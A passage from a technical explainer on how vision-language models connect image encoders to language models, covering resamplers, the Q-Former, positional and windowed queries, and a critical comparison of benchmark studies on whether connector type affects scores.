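| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 5.69 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The first query gives most of its weight to the bright patch, and the second spreads nearly all of its weight over the dark ones. To see what happens when the bright patch moves, write out a single output:

$$y_j = \frac{\sum_i \exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{c})\; v_i}{\sum_i \exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{c})}$$

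Shuffling the patches doesn't change any output, because both sums run over all the patches and the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter.

| Brightness (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Output of query 1 | Output of query −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 5.69 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 5.69 | 0.35 |
| 0, 8, 0, 8 (vertical edge) | 7.05 | 0.95 |
| 8, 0, 0, 8 (diagonal pattern) | 7.05 | 0.95 |
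| 4, 4, 4, 4 (uniform grey) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The queries distinguish the grey block from the edge, which averaging cannot do, but they cannot distinguish the edge from the diagonal pattern. Adding more queries would not help, because the edge and diagonal blocks contain the same four numbers.

Transformer image encoders usually add position information to the patches before their first layer, and some of it may remain in the features that the connector receives. Training can then produce a query that attends more to the upper left of the image. Even so, the query's output isn't tied to a fixed place. The seventh visual token might describe a dog on the left of one image and a road sign on the right of the next. The order of learned queries is arbitrary, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 the 25th visual token always corresponds to the first patch of the second row, so the language model can learn the layout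 from the order of the tokens. Probes can test how much of the layout remains in the outputs of a trained connector.

The softmax makes each query's weights add up to one, but it does not fix the total weight that a patch receives from all the queries. Several queries can therefore attend to the same patch while other patches contribute almost nothing to any output.

### The perceiver resampler

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) needed a connector for both images and videos, which produce very different numbers of features. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of features. For video, it processes one frame per second, and the model adds a trained embedding that marks each frame's time. The connector, called the perceiver resampler, passes a set of learned queries through a transformer, where they cross-attend to all the features. It produces 64 outputs regardless of the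 number of features. In tests on a small Flamingo model, the resampler scored higher than an MLP or an ordinary transformer with a similar number of parameters.

Flamingo does not put these 64 outputs into the language model's input sequence. DeepMind, which built the model, froze the language model and inserted new cross-attention layers between its existing ones. In these layers the text vectors supply the queries, and the resampler's outputs $Y$ supply the keys and values:

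$$h \leftarrow h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttention}(h, Y)$$

A feed-forward layer with the same kind of gate follows. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero in every inserted layer, so the language model initially behaves exactly as it did before, and training then opens the gates. Without the gates, the 3-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5, and training became unstable.

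Flamingo has two rounds of cross-attention. Trained queries in the resampler attend to the image features, and text vectors then attend to the resampler's 64 outputs at many depths of the language model. Inserting the new cross-attention layers after every fourth block instead of every block made training 66% faster but lowered performance by 1.9 points. Each text token can attend directly only to the most recent image before it in the prompt, though it can receive information about earlier images through the text in between.

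The name "resampler" often causes confusion. The survey by Zhu and colleagues uses it for the cross-attention layers inside the language model, but a resampler is a separate component that can be used without those layers. Idefics2, an open model from Hugging Face, does this. Its perceiver resampler outputs 64 visual tokens that go into the input sequence, where every layer of the language model updates them. In Flamingo, by contrast, the inserted cross-attention layers all read the same 64 vectors from the resampler.

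Laurençon and colleagues compared these two arrangements using the same image encoder and the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The cross-attention version had 2.5 billion new parameters and the input-token version had 740 million. The cross-attention version scored much higher with the encoder and language model frozen, but lower after LoRA training, which adds small trainable matrices to both networks. One likely reason is that a frozen language model cannot adapt its own layers to visual tokens, while the cross-attention version has billions of new weights that can adapt to them.

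The compression ratio of a resampler depends on the number of patches in the image. With 64 queries, the ratio is 9 for an image of 576 patches. Laurençon and colleagues give a ratio of 77 for Idefics2, which corresponds to about 4,900 patches. They found that performance held up at this ratio on most tasks but not on those that involve reading a lot of text. Sixty-four vectors may be enough to represent the objects in a photograph but too few for a scanned page, which can easily contain several hundred words.

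### The Q-Former and its two training stages

Learned queries must be trained to extract useful information from an image. The resampler's only training signal is the text that the language model should produce. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) argued that this signal is too weak when the language model is frozen, and gave its connector, the Q-Former, a separate training stage before connecting it to a language model.

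The Q-Former is a transformer that starts from the weights of BERT-base, an older language model with 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. It has 32 learned queries. The queries attend to one another in every block, and in every second block they also attend to the image features through cross-attention layers. These layers start from random weights because BERT has no cross-attention layers. A query can therefore take in information from the image, exchange information with the other queries, and then attend to the image again with an updated vector. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector.

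Its output is a narrow bottleneck. With a CLIP encoder at 224 pixels, the image features are 257 vectors of width 1,024 (256 patches and one summary vector), for a total of 263,168 numbers. The 32 outputs contain 24,576 numbers, less than a tenth as many.

The same self-attention layers can also process text. In the first training stage, the Q-Former receives images with captions and learns three tasks at once. Each task uses a different attention mask to control whether the queries and the caption can exchange information.

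| Objective | Queries can attend to the caption | Caption can attend to the queries | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | no | no | Tell the image's own caption from the other captions in the batch |
| Matching | yes | yes | Decide whether a caption belongs to the image |
| Generative | no | yes, and to its own earlier words | Write the caption |

For the contrastive objective, the model compares each query output $z_j$ with a single summary vector $t$ of the caption and keeps the highest similarity:

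$$s(\text{image}, \text{caption}) = \max_{j}\; \text{sim}(z_j, t)$$

Training makes this score higher for true pairs than for mismatched ones. Without the mask, queries could attend to the caption and copy from it. The score uses only the best-matching query, so for any given pair this objective does not directly train the other 31.

In the matching task, a small classifier processes each query output and the model averages the 32 results, so all the queries contribute. Some mismatched captions closely resemble the true one, so telling them apart requires attention to detail. In the generative task, the caption's words have no direct access to the image features, so all the visual information the model needs to write "a brown dog chases a ball" has to pass through the queries.

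The BLIP-2 paper tested the generative objective by fine-tuning the Q-Former and image encoder to match images with captions, with and without it. Including the objective raised the share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first from 84.5% to 85.4%. The gain is small but consistent with the paper's argument that writing captions improves what the queries extract.

All three objectives reward information that appears in captions. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because the queries learn to leave out irrelevant visual information, but a later question may depend on details that are irrelevant to the caption. Captions rarely mention the digits on a number plate or the exact position of a cup, so the first stage does little to train the queries to retain them.

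The second stage connects the Q-Former to a frozen language model. A linear layer maps the 32 outputs to the language model's width, and the results go in front of the text as visual tokens. Training adjusts only the Q-Former and the linear layer to make the language model produce the right text. This stage has only 103 to 108 million trainable parameters, presumably because the parts that process captions are no longer used.

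The first stage ran for 250,000 steps. With the CLIP encoder, each step used 2,320 image-text pairs, for a total of 580 million, about a thousand times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector received in its first stage. The second stage added 80,000 steps. *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (Choraria, Basu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first stage doesn't involve a language model, so builders can reuse its result with different ones. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes BLIP-2 as a template for joining frozen networks through a trainable bridge.

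In *BLIP-2*, Li and colleagues also trained versions without the first stage. These scored much lower on visual questions with both language model families they tried, FlanT5 and OPT. With OPT, the score fell as training went on. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but the language model was frozen, so the Q-Former's outputs must have become less useful for answering questions. The experiment shows that a Q-Former needs more than the second stage provides, but the first stage's three objectives may not be the reason, because leaving out that stage also removes three quarters of the training steps.

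BLIP-2 attracted attention because it scored 65.0 on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, without training on that task, while the largest Flamingo model scored 56.3. BLIP-2 had 188 million trained parameters and Flamingo had 10.2 billion. The two also differ in encoder, data and language model, and the choice of language model has a large effect on BLIP-2's score. With the same encoder and connector design, BLIP-2 scored 52.3 with a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model and 63.0 with FlanT5-XL, an instruction-trained model with about 3 billion parameters. That 10.7-point gap is larger than BLIP-2's 8.7-point lead over Flamingo.

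Choraria and colleagues question whether the Q-Former's outputs should enter the language model at its input. They passed the same text passages through a BERT-initialised Q-Former and through FlanT5, then fitted linear maps from the Q-Former's outputs to FlanT5's input word vectors and to its encoder outputs. The maps predicted the encoder outputs more accurately. The experiment used only text and a Q-Former without image training, so the result is stronger evidence about BERT than about visual tokens.

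They then built a small model that sends the Q-Former's outputs directly to FlanT5's decoder, skipping its encoder. It scored 63.3% on VQAv2, compared with 57.7% for a model with the usual arrangement. The new model also gave the Q-Former the language model's encoding of the prompt, which may account for part of the gain. Neither model had BLIP-2's large-scale pretraining.

### Showing the queries the instruction

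In the designs described so far, the connector produces the same outputs for an image whatever the user asks. If a resampler has 64 outputs, the same 64 have to serve for every possible question, and any visual information they leave out never reaches the language model.

InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, gives the user's instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model. In the notation of Choraria and colleagues, slightly simplified, the visual tokens are

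$$t_{qv} = Q(t_q, v(i), p)$$

where $t_q$ is the set of learned queries, $v(i)$ the image features and $p$ the instruction. The language model then receives both $t_{qv}$ and $p$.

The mechanism needs no new parts, because the Q-Former can already process text and queries in the same self-attention layers:

1. The words of the instruction enter the Q-Former beside the learned queries.
2. In self-attention, the queries take up information from those words, which changes their vectors.
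3. In the next cross-attention layer, the changed vectors produce different scores, so the weights shift to other patches.

In the four-patch example, a question about the dark part of the picture might change the first query from 1 to −1. The weight on the bright patch would then fall from 0.71 to 0.04.

BLIP-2's developers already showed the queries the question when they fine-tuned the model on visual questions, expecting it to guide the cross-attention to more informative regions. The fine-tuned model scored 82.2 on VQAv2, but this score does not isolate the effect of showing them the question, because the model had also trained on questions of that kind, retrained its image encoder and received larger images.

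Instruction-aware queries let InstructBLIP select visual information relevant to the question before the language model processes it. In LLaVA, this selection can happen only at the question tokens or later. Weak selection inside InstructBLIP's language model therefore does not imply that the whole system selects weakly.

The drawback is that if a second question in a conversation is about a different part of the picture, the tokens from the first question may not contain the answer, and the connector has to process the image features again. Laurençon and colleagues object similarly to designs that put the prompt into the image encoder, because a later prompt may refer back to earlier ones.

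### What the queries attend to

If each query specialised, with one for people, one for text and one for the background, the visual tokens would resemble words, each with its own meaning. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Slot-VLM*, looked for such a division in BLIP-2's trained Q-Former. They plotted the attention weights of all 32 queries over two images, separately for each of the 12 attention heads, which makes 384 maps per image.

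A single query attended to different regions in different heads. Within a head, a few queries usually received most of the information. Xu and colleagues found no obvious evidence that the queries had learned separate meanings. DeCo, a connector study from the same year, also found queries that repeat one another.

Xu and colleagues used only two images and judged the maps by eye. The Q-Former also has several cross-attention layers, and self-attention mixes information among the queries between those layers, so a map of attention weights does not fully describe what an output contains. The finding is still expected, because nothing in the softmax formula discourages two queries from attending to the same patch, and the training objectives do not require the queries to divide the image by object.

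Xu and colleagues' alternative, slot attention, makes the queries compete. For each patch, it applies the softmax across the queries instead of across the patches:

$$A_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{c})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_m \cdot k_i/\sqrt{c})}$$

Each patch's weights across the queries now sum to one, and the computation repeats several times so that the division can sharpen. In the first table's example, the bright patch's weights would be 0.98 for query 1 and 0.02 for query −1. Slot-VLM, a video model, first trains this module to reconstruct the image features from its outputs. In one video, separate outputs corresponded to the background, a person's body, the head and a barbell, though the boundaries were rough.

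When Xu and colleagues replaced slot attention with a Q-Former trained in a similar way, accuracy fell on MSVD-QA, a test of questions about short videos. The version that summarises individual frames scored 70.9% with the Q-Former and 73.4% with slot attention. The version that follows each image region over time scored 72.2% and 73.2%. These results fit the idea that separated tokens are easier for a language model to use, but they don't prove it, because slot attention also differs from the Q-Former in architecture and initial weights.

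### Giving the queries a place

If queries lose track of position, an obvious repair is to add it back. A two-dimensional positional embedding is a vector that depends on a patch's row and column. Adding it to the key gives

$$k_i = W_K^{\top} x_i + p(\text{row}_i, \text{column}_i)$$

so the score now depends on both content and place. In the four-patch example, suppose $p$ is 1 for the top row and −1 for the bottom row. With the bright patch at the top left, the output of query 1 becomes 6.83, and with the bright patch at the bottom right it becomes 2.55. Without the embedding, both were 5.69.

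The language model still cannot determine the position directly from such an output. A value of 2.55 could come from a bright patch at the bottom or a dimmer one at the top. The combined outputs of many queries, each weighting different places more heavily, can make the layout clearer.

According to Laurençon and colleagues, the open model MiniCPM-V 2.6 has a perceiver resampler with 64 queries, like Idefics2, but adds two-dimensional positional embeddings. Qwen-VL, the 2023 predecessor of the Qwen models with patch mergers, also used two-dimensional positions, in a single-layer cross-attention connector.

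Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Resampler*, go further and give each query a home in the image. They divide the grid of patches into $M$ regions and make the centre of each region the anchor of one query. With LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 patches and 144 queries, each region is a 2 × 2 block. They then add a term to the attention scores:

$$O = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}} + \beta B\right)V$$

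The entry of $B$ for a query and a patch starts at 0 if the patch lies in a square window around the query's anchor and at −1 otherwise. $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference for patches inside the window. The connector runs three such modules in parallel, with windows of different sizes, and a small network merges their outputs for each query into one visual token.

The window favors the patches inside it but does not block the rest of the image. For $\beta = 1$, a patch outside the window gets 37% of the weight of a patch inside with the same content score. A window of 2 × 2 patches leaves 572 outside, so if all the content scores were equal, the four patches inside would together get only about 2% of the weight. They would get half if $\beta$ were about 5. Whether a query stays local therefore depends heavily on $\beta$ and on how much the content scores differ.

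The experiments follow LLaVA-1.5's training recipe and use its 7-billion-parameter language model. Scores are averages over ten benchmarks, given as a percentage of LLaVA-1.5's scores with its MLP projector and 576 visual tokens. MQT-LLaVA is an earlier model with learned queries.

| Visual tokens | MS-Resampler | MQT-LLaVA | 2 × 2 or larger patch merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 101.15 | 97.09 | 96.92 |
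| 64 | 100.07 | 95.25 | 94.18 |
| 36 | 99.32 | 94.73 | 91.60 |

When the number of tokens drops from 144 to 36, MS-Resampler loses less than two points, while the merger loses more than five. Using 144 tokens cuts total compute by three quarters and the time to run the tests by one quarter, from 185 minutes to 138.

The average exceeds 100% only because of three of the ten benchmarks, ScienceQA, MM-Vet and MMStar. The other seven average 99.4%. The score on TextVQA, which involves reading text in photographs, fell from 58.2 to 57.2. With other language models, the 144-token version reached 98.8% of the full model's performance with a 13-billion-parameter model and 97.7% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

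The ablations only partly support the idea that the gains come from using windows of several sizes. They use eight of the benchmarks, on which the full design scores 100.59%. With a single module, the score was between 99.56% and 100.01% for every window size from 2 to 24, so window size hardly mattered. Three modules with windows of 6, 8 and 12 scored 98.20%, lower than any of those three sizes achieved alone. Differences of about a point may therefore be due as much to chance in training as to the design.

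On the same eight benchmarks, MQT-LLaVA averages 97.05% and MS-Resampler with one module and its largest window averages 99.69%, which closes about three quarters of the gap between MQT-LLaVA and the full design. This window covers most of the image for a query near the centre but only 13 × 13 patches for a query in the corner, so the anchors may still have some influence. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the preference for nearby patches altogether, and Li and colleagues report that this version scored lower than the full design.

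## Whether connector type changes benchmark scores

Benchmark scores show an effect of connector type only if the connectors produce the same number of visual tokens. Since 2023, researchers have reported differences of 0.4 to 12 points at equal token counts.

### MM1: three connectors that all compress

The claim that connector type hardly matters comes from *MM1*, in which McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024) describe a family of vision-language models they built at Apple. To choose a design, they trained small models and changed one component at a time. Their base model joined a ViT-L/14 image encoder, trained with CLIP's method, to a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Its training data were 45% captioned images, 45% web documents that mix text and images, and 10% plain text.

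"MM1: Methods, Analysis & Insights from Multimodal LLM Pre-training" compared three connectors: average pooling followed by a linear layer, attention pooling with learned queries, and Honeybee's C-Abstractor. Each connector produced 64 or 144 visual tokens from images 224 or 336 pixels wide, so the ratio of image patches to visual tokens ranged from 1.8 to 9.

| Side of the image (pixels) | Patch features | Ratio with 64 tokens | Ratio with 144 tokens |
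|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 256 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 336 | 576 | 9 | 4 |

McKinzie and colleagues tested models on three captioning tasks (COCO, NoCaps and TextCaps) and five image question-answering benchmarks (VQAv2, TextVQA, VizWiz, GQA and OK-VQA), with zero, four and eight worked examples in the prompt. Scores rose with the number of visual tokens and with image resolution, but no connector was consistently the best.

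In a separate test of image encoders with a 2.9-billion-parameter language model, increasing the ViT-L encoder's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels raised the average zero-shot score from 36.9 to 39.9 and the eight-shot score from 62.2 to 66.0. The base configuration gives the language model 144 tokens at either resolution, so the gain came from better features, not a longer input.

McKinzie and colleagues repeated the connector comparison after instruction tuning, this time with a 3-billion-parameter language model. With 336-pixel images and 144 tokens, all three connectors scored very similarly. Average pooling matched the C-Abstractor with few tokens, and the C-Abstractor did best with more. The ranking differed slightly from the one before instruction tuning, as we would expect if the real differences are small. They chose the C-Abstractor with 144 tokens for the final models, noting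 that the architecture seemed to matter less than the token count.

The main limit of this experiment is that all three connectors compress. McKinzie and colleagues did not test an MLP projector that keeps every patch, or a patch merger of the kind most open models now use. Their result therefore applies to a choice among three ways of producing 64 or 144 tokens, and does not measure how much a model loses by compressing at all.

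They also report no repeated runs with different random seeds. In early experiments they had found that the seed of the input pipeline could have "non-negligible impact" on the resulting model, so they trained every model on the same examples in the same order. That makes the comparison fairer, but with only one run per setting, chance could still produce a one-point gap or hide a real one.

Two other choices may have made the connectors look more alike. First, the connector test before instruction tuning used the smaller language model, which may have been unable to make use of better visual tokens. McKinzie and colleagues switched to the larger model for the encoder test so that it would have enough capacity to benefit from larger encoders. Second, three of the eight tasks were captioning tasks, and captions usually depend more on the main objects and the scene than on small details.

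### Honeybee's case for locality

MM1's result contradicted what Cha and colleagues had concluded from their work on Honeybee in December 2023. They plotted a resampler's attention over a photograph and found that it concentrated on a man and mostly missed the meals, the cups and the people in the background. On six spatial tasks from MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench, a linear projector scored higher than the resampler. They concluded that the resampler lost local detail, and designed the C-Abstractor and D-Abstractor to keep it.

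A resampler usually produces fewer tokens than a linear projector, so comparing their benchmark scores can mix the effect of connector type with the effect of token count. A single attention map is weak evidence about what a trained connector does in general.

Honeybee scored well above earlier models on MMBench (73.6, compared with a previous best of 67.7) and on the perception part of MME (1,661, compared with 1,531). On the image questions of SEED-Bench, it led by only half a point, 68.6 to 68.1. These scores reflect the whole system, including training data made up of 200 million captioned images and about 8 million other examples. Half of the paper is about how to combine such data. The scores show that a model with a C-Abstractor can perform very well, but a different connector with the same data might have done about as well.

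Cha and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen in both stages of training Honeybee, whereas McKinzie and colleagues froze nothing when training MM1. An encoder trained together with its connector can learn to arrange information so that pooling or attention preserves it. When the encoder is frozen, only the connector can adapt to preserve that information, which may be one reason connector design mattered more in Honeybee.

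### Adding an uncompressed MLP

*To Preserve or To Compress* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, October 2024) made the comparison missing from MM1. It tested an MLP projector, average pooling, the C-Abstractor and a Q-Former, using LLaVA-1.5's training recipe with Llama 2 as the language model. The MLP produced 256, 576 or 1,024 tokens for images of 224, 336 or 448 pixels, respectively. In the main comparison, the other three connectors always produced 144 tokens.

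They sorted the questions in MMBench, MME and SEED-Bench into three groups. Coarse-grained perception covers properties of the whole image, such as its style or the kind of scene. Fine-grained perception covers reading text and identifying details such as the colour or position of one object. The remaining questions require reasoning.

| Connector | Fine-grained, 224 px | Fine-grained, 336 px | Fine-grained, 448 px | Coarse-grained, 448 px | Reasoning, 448 px |
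|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP projector | 53.8 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 60.4 |
| Average pooling | 53.5 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| C-Abstractor | 49.3 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 60.3 |
| Q-Former | 42.7 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 69.6 | 57.0 |

The pooling connector in this study averages the patches and then applies the same two-layer MLP, so the difference between the first two rows is a fairly clean measure of pooling's effect. At 336 pixels, pooling lowers scores by 7.1 points on fine-grained questions but only 0.8 on coarse-grained ones and 1.2 on reasoning.

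Lin and colleagues' scores do not show a steady decline in the MLP's advantage over compressing connectors as resolution increases, although they conclude that the advantage diminishes. On fine-grained questions, the MLP led average pooling by 0.4 points at 224 pixels, 7.1 at 336 and 1.3 at 448. It led the C-Abstractor by 4.5, 3.3 and 3.5 points at the same resolutions.

The results at 448 pixels are also the hardest to interpret. Lin and colleagues adapted an encoder built for 336 pixels by interpolating its position embeddings, which they say may have hurt the models' performance. With only 1.23 million training examples, the language model may also have learned too little to make good use of 1,024 visual tokens. We therefore cannot infer from these results that compression becomes harmless at high resolution.

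Scores on other benchmarks confirm that the effect of connector type depends on the kind of question. On TextVQA at 336 pixels, the MLP scored 56.4, the C-Abstractor 54.4, average pooling 53.9 and the Q-Former 46.9. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that often depend more on knowledge than on small visual details, all four scored between 70.2 and 71.4. A test suite with many questions like those in ScienceQA would make the connectors look interchangeable.

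Some of the results look unreliable. At 448 pixels, average pooling scored 75.1 on VQAv2 with 64 tokens but 68.3 with 144 tokens, although it had scored 76.4 with 144 tokens at the lower resolution. A failed run or a copying error is more likely than a real loss of eight points, but Lin and colleagues do not report repeated runs that would help to decide.

The Q-Former's poor result is harder to dismiss because it recurs at every resolution. At 448 pixels, it scored 12 points lower than average pooling on fine-grained questions, though both used 144 tokens. Its training loss also fell more slowly than the other connectors'. Lin and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, since InstructBLIP, which also has a Q-Former, was trained on 130.2 million examples, about a hundred times as many. LLaVA-1.5's recipe also lacks an equivalent of the separate pretraining that BLIP-2 gave its Q-Former. The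 test is therefore a fair measure of the Q-Former under LLaVA's recipe, but it doesn't show how well one could perform with more data or separate pretraining.

The same study compares the two simplest connectors, which always produce equal numbers of tokens. At 224 pixels, a single linear layer scored 69.5 on VQAv2 and 50.3 on GQA, and the two-layer MLP scored 73.3 and 53.8. At 336 pixels, the linear layer nearly matched the MLP, with 78.4 and 62.5 against 78.7 and 63.2. A stronger encoder may produce features that need less conversion, and the language model can do some of the conversion itself once it is also being trained.

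Compression cut training time at 448 pixels from 23 hours with the MLP to 9.4 hours with the C-Abstractor on the same eight GPUs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommended the C-Abstractor or average pooling at that resolution, even though the MLP still scored highest on fine-grained questions.

### Learned queries with more training data

Two other results from 2024 were more favorable to learned queries. Idefics2's resampler needed only 64 tokens for most tasks that did not require reading much text. Huang, Ji and colleagues trained several connectors on about 65 million image-text examples, roughly fifty times as many as LLaVA-1.5 used (*Accelerating Pre-training of Multimodal LLMs via Chain-of-Sight*, 2024).

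Chain-of-Sight is a connector made of resamplers whose queries read windows of different sizes. In the version with 80 tokens, 16 queries read the whole image and 64 read windows of 4 × 4 patches. At 224 pixels, this connector averaged 84.1 over twelve tests, while a linear layer with 256 tokens averaged 84.2. Pretraining with the 80 tokens took about half as long. The averages look high because captioning scores can exceed 100.

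Huang and colleagues also trained a standard resampler, but they fine-tuned it with 448-pixel images, so its scores are comparable with those of Chain-of-Sight at the same resolution but not with those of the linear layer.

| Visual tokens | Standard resampler | Chain-of-Sight |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| 336 | 86.8 | 87.2 |

With 80 tokens, the windows added 2.7 points, but more than half of that gain came from one captioning test, TextCaps, on which Chain-of-Sight scored 134.5 and the standard resampler 115.8. With 336 tokens, the windows added only 0.4 points. The standard resampler gained 2.4 points from the additional tokens, so it could use more queries under this recipe.

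### A matched comparison from 2026

Fang, Qin and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *LLaVA-UHD v4* (May 2026). They joined the SigLIP 2 image encoder to a Qwen3 language model and trained two versions that differed only in the connector. One used a resampler, and the other used a patch merger, which they call an MLP. Both versions received the image as a small overview plus a set of slices, which the encoder processed separately.

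The comparison used the same compression ratio for both connectors, first 4 and then 16, and varied the amount of training data. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks: MMMU, MathVista, the English and Chinese versions of MMBench, MMStar, HallusionBench, AI2D and OCRBench.

| Compression ratio | Training examples | Resampler | Patch merger | Lead of the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 million | 67.3 | 70.6 | 3.3 |
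| 4 | 8 million | 66.6 | 73.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 4 million | 67.5 | 68.2 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 8 million | 69.4 | 70.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 16 million | 72.1 | 72.5 | 0.4 |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. A summary table in the same paper lists slightly different averages, with leads of 3.6 and 6.9 points at a ratio of 4, but the pattern is the same.

At a ratio of 4, each connector gives the language model four times as many visual tokens as at a ratio of 16. With the additional tokens, the patch merger scored 2.7 points higher when it had 8 million training examples, while the resampler scored 2.8 points lower. Doubling the resampler's training data at a ratio of 4 did not help, and its score on OCRBench, the text-reading test, fell from 73.9 to 68.7.

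The resampler seems to have had trouble learning to use so many queries, rather than lacking room, because the larger set of tokens could hold everything the smaller set held. Fang and colleagues attribute the merger's lead to its built-in spatial layout, which the resampler has to learn from data. They rule out capacity as the cause because the resampler had more parameters at the lower compression ratio, where it lost by the widest margin. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the resampler a built-in spatial layout.

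Another related experiment used various methods to reduce the number of tokens by a factor of 4 after the image encoder's sixth layer, then reduced it by another factor of 4 in the connector. Joining the patches of each 2 × 2 block and applying a new MLP gave an average score of 69.8. Cross-attention restricted to the block, with the top left patch as the query, gave 70.5. Attention can evidently compress patches well when each output summarises a fixed region. This result is only loosely comparable to the resampler's, because here the queries come from the image itself and the later encoder layers can adapt to the compressed tokens.

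At a ratio of 16 with 16 million examples, the merger's lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. The merger was ahead on four benchmarks and tied on three, while the resampler was ahead by 2.8 points on HallusionBench. Without that benchmark, the merger's lead would be 0.9 points. Fang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the merger's MMMU score at a ratio of 4 fell from 61.9 to 60.3 when the training data doubled, which gives some idea of the noise.

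The paper's claim that the gap narrows with more data also calls for caution. At a ratio of 16, the lead rose from 0.7 to 1.2 and then fell to 0.4 as the data increased, which is not a clear trend. No run used a ratio of 4 with 16 million examples, so we do not know whether more training would have closed the larger gap.

Fang and colleagues also varied several other design choices under similar conditions, so their results show how large the connector's effect is by comparison.

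| Change | Gain in the average score |
|---|---|
| Patch merger instead of resampler, ratio of 4 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Patch merger instead of resampler, ratio of 16 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Ratio of 4 instead of 16, with the patch merger | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Encoding the image in slices instead of as a whole, with the patch merger | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| 64 million training examples instead of 4 million, with the patch merger at a ratio of 16 | 8.0 |

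At a ratio of 16, the choice of connector mattered about as much as the choice between slices and the whole image, and far less than the amount of data. At a ratio of 4, the choice of connector mattered more than quadrupling the number of tokens.

### Why the studies disagree

The compression ratio alone cannot explain the disagreement. MM1's connectors also had a ratio of 4, with 336-pixel images and 144 tokens, yet McKinzie and colleagues found hardly any difference between connector types at that setting. The number of queries may matter more. If the slices in LLaVA-UHD v4 are about 448 pixels wide, as the resolution limits suggest, a ratio of 4 requires roughly 200 or more queries per slice, and an image has several slices. A ratio of 16 requires about 50 to 64 per slice, close to the lower setting in MM1 and the 64 in Idefics2. Ordinary resamplers have done comparatively well with about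 that many queries.

More queries seem to need more training. Fang and colleagues' resampler scored lower with four times as many tokens after up to 8 million examples, while the standard resampler of Huang and colleagues improved with about four times as many after 65 million. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the encoder and the benchmarks, so this is only a suggestive contrast. But it fits the results of the other studies:

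| Study | Training examples | How the connector with learned queries did |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1.23 million | 12 points below average pooling on fine-grained questions at 448 pixels |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 to 16 million | 0.4 to 6.7 points below a patch merger |
| Huang and colleagues | about 65 million | Level with a linear layer, using windows and fewer tokens |
| McKinzie and colleagues | drawn from over 2 billion captioned images and 600 million documents | No consistent difference from pooling or the C-Abstractor |

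McKinzie and colleagues do not say how long their connector runs were, but each training step of an MM1 model includes about a million visual tokens, or around 7,000 images at 144 tokens each. Even 10,000 steps would cover about 70 million images, more than four times as many examples as in Fang and colleagues' largest connector comparison.

Training set size cannot be the whole explanation, however, because MS-Resampler and the earlier MQT-LLaVA both outscored a patch merger under LLaVA-1.5's recipe. The anchors in MS-Resampler may replace some of what a plain resampler would have to learn, but MQT-LLaVA's lead shows that small training sets do not hurt all learned-query designs equally.

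Pretraining the connector separately, as BLIP-2's developers did, is another way to make up for what joint training lacks. Even when a study trains every connector with the same recipe, that recipe may suit some better than others. A patch merger has little to learn about which parts of the image to draw on, while a Q-Former has to learn this from scratch, and a short alignment stage on captions may not be enough.

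The size of the gap also depends on the benchmarks chosen. At a ratio of 4 and with 8 million examples, Fang and colleagues' merger led the resampler by 14.9 points on OCRBench and 9.5 on MathVista, but by only 2.4 on MMMU. In Lin and colleagues' study, the MLP, average pooling and the C-Abstractor scored within 0.3 points of one another on reasoning at 448 pixels, but their fine-grained scores differed by up to 3.5 points. MM1's average combined captions with questions about photographs and included only two tasks centred on reading text, TextCaps and TextVQA. Such an average can differ little between connectors even if one is clearly worse for documents.

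### What the newest results support

MM1's conclusion that connector type matters little still looks reasonable for models that compress heavily and train on a lot of data. The 0.4-point gap at a compression ratio of 16 is small enough that a builder could choose the connector for its speed or simplicity. But the conclusion no longer holds as a rule for all connectors. Fang and colleagues fixed the encoder, language model, data and token count, and still found gaps of 3.3 and 6.7 points at a ratio of 4. They didn't repeat the runs with different seeds, but those gaps are too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

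Connector type can also matter more as compression increases. Yang and colleagues' regression compressor had a larger lead over the standard patch merger with 3 × 3 blocks than with 2 × 2 blocks. Both connectors keep the image grid, and stronger compression makes the method of merging more important because each token has to summarise more patches. Compression has the opposite effect when a grid connector is compared with free queries, because a grid with fewer tokens preserves less layout.

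For a new model trained on millions of examples, a patch merger is the safer default, particularly if users will ask about documents. The evidence against learned queries comes mainly from briefly trained queries that had no fixed place in the image. No recent comparison of this quality includes an uncompressed MLP. Fang and colleagues started at a compression ratio of 4, so the best estimate of how much the first fourfold compression lowers scores is still Lin and colleagues' test at 336 pixels, which used a small training set and single runs.

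## What information the connector loses

A connector that scores lower than another with the same number of visual tokens may have discarded visual information, or it may have passed the information on in a form that the language model failed to use.

### Three meanings of loss

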